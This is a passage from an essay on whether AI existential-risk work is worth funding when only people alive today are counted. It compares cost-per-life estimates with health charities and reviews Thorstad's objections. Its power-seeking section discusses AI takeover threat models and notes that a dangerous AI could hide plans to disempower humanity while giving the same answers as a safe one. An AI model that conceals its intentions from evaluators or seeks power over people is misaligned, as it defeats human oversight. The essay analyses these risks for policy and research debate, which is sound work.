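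The comparison with animal welfare is the hardest to settle because it depends on how much an animal's suffering counts compared with a human death. But commenters noted that someone who counts only those already alive must also leave out most of the animals. Farmed chickens live between 40 days and two years, so campaigns for better conditions mostly help birds that haven't hatched yet.

Another commenter argued that the first billion dollars spent on existential risk would achieve far more than later billions, and that a donation today adds to the later billions, where returns are probably 10 to 100 times lower. The table shows Lifland's figure with this reduction applied, alongside the other estimates, and assumes throughout that a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people now alive. To match a health charity that saves a life for $5,000, $1 billion must reduce the risk of catastrophe by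 0.0025 percentage points.

| Estimate | Cut in risk per $1 billion, in percentage points | Cost per present life |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, AI work | 0.033 | $375 |
| The same, with returns 10 times lower | 0.0033 | $3,750 |
| The same, with returns 100 times lower | 0.00033 | $37,500 |
| Greaves and MacAskill, AI work | at least 0.001 | at most $12,500 |
| Shulman and Thornley, whole programme, best estimate | 0.00125 | $10,000 |
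| The same, cautious estimate | 0.00025 | $50,000 |

The cost estimates differ by a factor of more than 100, with some below $5,000 and some above. All of them rest on judgement about what the money would achieve, because nobody has measured how much any AI safety project lowers the risk of extinction. On the cautious figure that Greaves and MacAskill use to defend longtermism, AI work would save two-fifths as many present lives per dollar as a health charity. So the argument from present lives makes AI risk work a reasonable candidate for a donor's money, but it doesn't show that it is the best one.

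### The cost of delay

People alive today also stand to gain from advanced AI, and slowing it down would make some of them miss the benefits. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, examines this trade-off from the standpoint of existing people only. The paper supposes that they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, an immediate launch beats never launching when

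(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. The threshold depends on the huge gain in lifespan. If superintelligence raised the 40 years only to 60, it would be 33%.

Such long lives would also multiply what each person loses in a catastrophe by 35. This makes safety research more valuable but hardly helps it compete with health charities, because a child saved from malaria today could live the same 1,400 years. The comparison again depends on the number of lives saved, and differences in age no longer matter much.

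The effect on decisions about delay is larger. In Bostrom's basic model, each person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year before the launch. If the risk from AI is 20%, waiting a year raises life expectancy only if it cuts that risk by at least about two percentage points. If the risk is 2%, waiting a year can't be worthwhile even if it removes the risk, because 2.5% of people would die in the meantime. In the model, launching at once is usually best when the risk is low, and waiting for a few years is usually best when it is higher. Long delays make sense only if the risk starts very high and safety research makes slow but useful progress.

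The model's constant death rate of 2.5% a year exaggerates the number of deaths during a short delay. It implies 200 million deaths a year, whereas Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. The true rate is lower because much of the world is young. At 0.8%, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts a 20% risk by at least about 0.6 percentage points, or a 2% risk by about a third. Deaths per year would rise as today's population aged, so the correction matters most for short pauses.

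Bostrom's later models add discounting, better quality of life and a more realistic account of safety research. Researchers would probably learn fastest once they could study the finished system, so in many versions it is best to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely. The best date is earlier for the old and the sick, who have the most to lose by waiting, than for the young and healthy, who can wait for better odds. Bostrom makes no policy recommendations based on this, partly because a pause could push AI development into military programmes or less careful countries.

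A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected people to quote the paper in support of acceleration. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the standpoint of existing people as correct all things considered, but thought it could be part of a more plausible view.

The objection applies to slowing AI down, which much AI safety work doesn't do. Research that makes a system safer without delaying its launch costs present people only money. With long pauses, someone who counts only present people will refuse to wait any longer once the deaths during another year of delay outweigh the safety gained. Bostrom, by contrast, argued in 2003 that even very long delays can be worth it for the sake of future generations if they reduce existential risk.

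## Thorstad's answers and how far they reach the case from present lives

Thorstad conceded part of the case from present lives in 2023. Near the end of *High risk, low reward*, he allows that some work on existential risk may be worth its cost for people alive today, and writes that his arguments "will do little to challenge the value of such interventions". How much work meets that standard depends on what it costs and achieves, which the paper doesn't estimate.

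An earlier passage in the paper fits poorly with this concession. Critics complain that consequentialism, the view that we should do whatever has the best consequences, would make people neglect today's poor for the sake of future generations. Thorstad replies that if existential risk is high, it may be better to spend money on present people. His reply treats reducing existential risk and helping present people as rival uses of money, but preventing an AI catastrophe in the next 20 years would do both.

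Thorstad doesn't seem to have replied to the present-lives case at any length. In October 2025 he told Into AI Safety that he was collecting his objections in a book, *Beyond Longtermism*, which would end by defending a short- or medium-term alternative. Several of his existing arguments are relevant to the case, although he aimed most of them at longtermism.

### The price of saving a life

In the same interview, Thorstad said that effective altruists had moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year, if not billions, from work that saves a life for every $5,000 to high salaries in AI safety. Because the movement judges each extra dollar by the most good it could do, he thinks it has "a pretty high bar" to clear when it takes money from health programmes with strong evidence behind them.

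This argument applies fully to the present-lives case, because both sides of the comparison count present lives saved. The podcast's host, Jacob Haimes, estimated that AI safety received about $180 million in 2024. At $5,000 per life, that money could have saved 36,000 lives. To save as many in expectation among 8 billion people, the year's AI safety work would have had to lower the chance of extinction by 0.00045 percentage points, or about 1 in 220,000.

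Nobody can check whether the work achieved that, though it sounds easy, whereas researchers can count how many children die with and without bed nets. Donors tend to pick the projects with the highest estimates, which are the most likely to be too high. Someone who wants to save the most lives in expectation therefore has a reason to mark down untested estimates, even though they have no reason to prefer certainty for its own sake.

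AI work also has to compete with work on other catastrophes. Lifland estimated that preventing nuclear war would cost $1,250 per life saved, assuming a 40% chance of war in the next century, 5 billion deaths on average, and a cost of $25 billion to remove 1% of the risk. Such a war would usually leave enough survivors for humanity to recover, so longtermists have much less reason to worry about it than about extinction. For someone who counts only present lives, it is five-eighths as bad as extinction, because it would kill on average 5 billion of the 8 billion people alive.

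Thorstad's bar doesn't apply to the government spending that Shulman and Thornley defend, because a government that decides not to protect its citizens from AI is unlikely to spend the savings on bed nets abroad.

### How likely an AI catastrophe is

Thorstad's 2022 argument used a 20% estimate of the risk, taken from the people he was criticizing. In his review of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, he put his own estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at only 0.00002%, or one in 5 million. Christian Tarsney, another philosopher who reviewed the report, put it at 3.5%.

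If Thorstad is right, the present-lives case fails. A one in 5 million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 1,600 expected deaths. At $5,000 per life, removing the risk completely would be worth only $8 million. The table shows the cost of AI work per present life saved at different levels of risk. It keeps Lifland's assumption that $3 billion removes 1% of the risk, however large or small the risk is.

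| Risk of AI catastrophe | Cost per present life | Cost if returns are 10 times lower |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $375 | $3,750 |
| 3.5% | about $1,070 | about $10,700 |
| 0.75% | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| 0.1% | $37,500 | $375,000 |
| 0.00002% | about $190 million | about $1.9 billion |

On Lifland's assumption, AI work matches the health charity if the risk is 0.75%. If returns are 10 times lower, the risk has to be 7.5%. The case from present lives therefore holds at risks below a pessimist's 20%, but it fails if the risk is very low, whereas longtermism might still justify the work by appealing to an enormous future.

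Uncertainty about the risk helps the case, though. Suppose someone is 90% sure that Thorstad's figure is right, and thinks the risk is 10% if it's wrong. They should act on a risk of about 1%. At that level, AI work costs $3,750 per life if Lifland's assumption holds. This calculation involves no tiny probabilities or astronomical numbers, so a policy of ignoring very small chances wouldn't affect it. To defeat the case by arguing that the risk is low, Thorstad needs arguments strong enough to rule out a risk of around 1%.

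Some of those arguments appear in his blog series *Exaggerating the risks*. It starts with climate change, where the evidence is easier to check, and then turns to risks such as AI. Thorstad told Into AI Safety that climate change is very bad but very unlikely to kill everyone, and that longtermists have exaggerated the risk from AI most, followed by pandemics. If longtermists overestimated the risk of extinction from climate change, that is a weak reason to distrust their figures for AI, because the two estimates depend on different evidence.

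#### The singularity hypothesis

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025) deals with AI directly. Thorstad told Into AI Safety that the accelerating growth the hypothesis predicts is usually supposed to be hyperbolic, meaning that it would reach infinity at a definite date. He thinks many critics' objection that nobody can define intelligence misses the point, because the philosopher David Chalmers has shown that the hypothesis can be restated in terms of any similar ability, such as performance on a large collection of reasoning tests.

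His own objections are about whether AI that improves itself could keep accelerating. Good ideas usually become harder to find as a field advances, so each improvement takes more work. A process with many steps can go no faster than its slowest step, and computer hardware eventually runs into physical limits. Self-improving AI would have to overcome all of these obstacles. In the interview, he also criticized *AI 2027*, a widely shared scenario of rapid AI progress, because its research was not strong enough to support its conclusions.

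Some defenders have answered with models. Thorstad complains that others retreat to a "weak singularity hypothesis", on which AI keeps improving until it reaches roughly human ability but need not accelerate. He regards this as a different claim that needs its own defence. But the present-lives case may require only this weaker claim. A very large number of AI systems with the skills of good engineers and virologists could be extremely dangerous without being thousands of times more intelligent than people. So the paper weakens the claim that AI will soon remove every other risk more than it weakens the claim that AI could kill billions of people.

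#### Power-seeking

Thorstad has a separate reply to the argument that AI systems will try to take power. *What power seeking theorems do not show*, a working paper from November 2024, already criticized it, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the current version. Carlsmith's form of the argument has six premises:

- By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
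- People will have strong incentives to build them.
- Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
- Some misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
- The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
- That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad concentrates on the claims that alignment is hard and that misaligned agents will seek power. Both draw on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for achieving almost any goal. He accepts that power is useful but denies that agents will therefore pursue it by any means. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for AI risk works only if AI agents care so little about such things that they would permanently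 disempower humanity.

Defenders reply that training can easily produce the wrong goals. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and the agent put a bucket over its head. Thorstad answers that such examples involve very simple systems, while language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

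This test shows that the model can identify what people consider wrong, but it is weak evidence of how a more capable system would act when pursuing a goal over weeks or months. Thorstad himself notes that an AI planning to disempower humanity would have no reason to reveal its plans. A dangerous system could therefore give the same answer as a safe one.

Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI will seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) studied an agent that moves between states, each with its own reward. Shutting down keeps the agent in one state forever, while staying on lets it choose among several. Most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states favor staying on, because the highest reward usually lies outside the shutdown state.

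Thorstad objects that an agent that avoids being switched off need not want to disempower anyone. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most arrangements of rewards favor entering it, so designers could make an agent harmless just by adding enough of these states. A clever agent would presumably see that the states are much the same. If so, the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

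His last objection is that the number of possible arrangements is weak evidence of which values an agent will have. Suppose Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives another possible set of values, but his upbringing made him very unlikely to end up with it. He expects training to have a similar effect on AI. Pessimists doubt that training is that reliable, and the theorem can't settle the question because it doesn't model how agents acquire their values.

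These are good objections to any claim to have proved that advanced AI will probably seize power, but they give much less support to an estimate of one in 5 million. Even if an argument fails to show that AI will probably seize power, there could still be a 1% chance that it will, which may be enough for the present-lives case. Thorstad leaves probabilities out of his papers, which makes it harder to get from his objections to an estimate as low as one in 5 million.

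Thorstad also notes that some philosophers deny that extinction would be a catastrophe, because people who are never born lose nothing. That argument doesn't weaken the case for protecting people who are already alive. But he also cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who argues that humanity could lose power in ways that fall well short of an existential catastrophe. If AI took control and left people to live comfortably, few present lives would be lost, so using the risk of takeover to estimate deaths can give too high a number.

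### The mistakes in the moral mathematics

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) argues that longtermists have overestimated the value of their work by many orders of magnitude. The first mistake is to confuse the risk over humanity's whole future with the risk in one period. Bostrom supposed that Earth could support 10^16 future lives over a billion years, and calculated that cutting extinction risk by one-millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. But this assumes that the cut raises humanity's chance of lasting the full billion years by that amount. Even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long requires an average extinction risk below about two in a million per century, far lower than most longtermists think the risk is today.

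The second mistake is to ignore other risks. Preventing a pandemic secures much less of the future if a war or an AI catastrophe is likely to follow. The third is to assume that the population will grow to fill whatever space it has. Birth rates are falling, and the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if fertility settles at about 1.66 children per woman, far fewer than the 50 million billion in William MacAskill's illustration of the future.

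Thorstad shows the effect of the first two mistakes by recalculating an estimate from Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie (2017). They considered spending $250 billion on biosecurity to remove 1% of the risk of a biological catastrophe, assuming 10 billion people alive at any time for the next million years. At the highest biological risk they considered, 2% per century, the cost per year of life saved changes as follows. The last two rows are not Thorstad's, but use the same inputs.

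| What the calculation counts | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|
| The original estimate | $0.125 |
| With a total existential risk of 20% per century | $50 |
| The same, if the spending reduces risk only in this century | $250 |
| Only life-years within this century | $1,250 |
| Only people alive today, with 40 years left each | about $3,900 |

Thorstad compares these costs with about $100 per life-year for the best health charities. Biosecurity looks 800 times more cost-effective than those charities in the original estimate, but two and a half times less cost-effective after his corrections. It looks much worse under Millett and Snyder-Beattie's lower estimates of biological risk.

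The $1,250 figure, like any count of present lives, doesn't depend on the total risk, because it leaves out everything after this century. Confusing the two kinds of risk can't inflate a count that uses only the risk people face in their own lifetimes, and future birth rates don't change the number of people alive now. Other risks matter slightly, since someone saved from AI might die in a pandemic instead. Ord estimates the main other risks this century at about 6%, so they lower the benefit by about 6% at most. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* disputes Thorstad's corrections by appealing to the size of the future, so it doesn't affect the count either.

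Biosecurity does badly here when we count only present lives, simply because $250 billion is a lot to pay to remove 1% of a 2% risk. Lifland's figures for AI are $3 billion to remove 1% of a 10% risk, which works out to about $9 per life-year if the catastrophe would otherwise happen immediately. The difference comes entirely from the assumed price and risk.

The correction for population also narrows the gap between valuing AI work for present people alone and valuing it for future people too. If only 30 billion more people will ever be born, the 8 billion alive today are more than a fifth of everyone whom extinction could affect. Counting future people then makes preventing extinction less than five times as valuable as it is for present people alone.

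Thorstad drew a stronger conclusion in the published paper than in the draft. He explained on the EA Forum that he had first written that, under many assumptions, the value of reducing existential risk is "far from astronomical". A referee found this too weak, so he wrote instead that short-term projects would be more valuable than long-term ones, even in models proposed by leading effective altruists. That comparison matters to donors, but AI work whose main benefit is to keep present people alive doesn't clearly fit either category.

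### Money and attention for other harms

Thorstad's remaining complaint is about how the focus on extreme risks has affected the field. He told Into AI Safety that "AI safety" should also cover problems like military uses of AI and the theft of information by foreign governments. In his view, funders have pushed the term, the research and the money towards existential risk, which makes it harder for people working on other harms to get support. He also points to the more than $600 million that the Future of Life Institute received for work on existential risk from AI, and argues that the case for this risk must be strong enough to justify so much concern.

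How much this counts against AI risk work depends on where the money would otherwise go. If a grant for preventing an AI takeover would have paid for work on surveillance or autonomous weapons, the donor has given up whatever that work would have achieved. But if the donor would have funded something unrelated to AI, work on other AI harms has lost nothing directly. Thorstad doesn't estimate how often each happens. Haimes noted that private investment in AI in 2024 was more than 800 times as large as spending on AI safety.

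The influence of money on research is a more serious problem for the present-lives case. Thorstad said that when large funders enter a small academic field, people start saying what the funders want to hear. He acknowledged that effective altruists and Silicon Valley donors have paid for much of his own work. Estimates of AI risk, and of how much a billion dollars would reduce it, come largely from people whose field depends on such donors. The estimates may still be right, but without measurements to correct them, even honest researchers could settle on figures several times too high. At Lifland's $375 per life, AI work could still beat the health charity after correcting for an error of that size, but at $3,750 it could not.

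Someone who counts only present lives also has no special reason to put extinction ahead of smaller disasters. An AI-assisted war that was certain to kill a million people would be as bad as a 1 in 8,000 chance of killing everyone. If the risk of extinction from an AI takeover were 1%, the takeover would be the larger problem, with 80 million expected deaths, but at Thorstad's figure of 1 in 5 million, the war would be more than 600 times worse.
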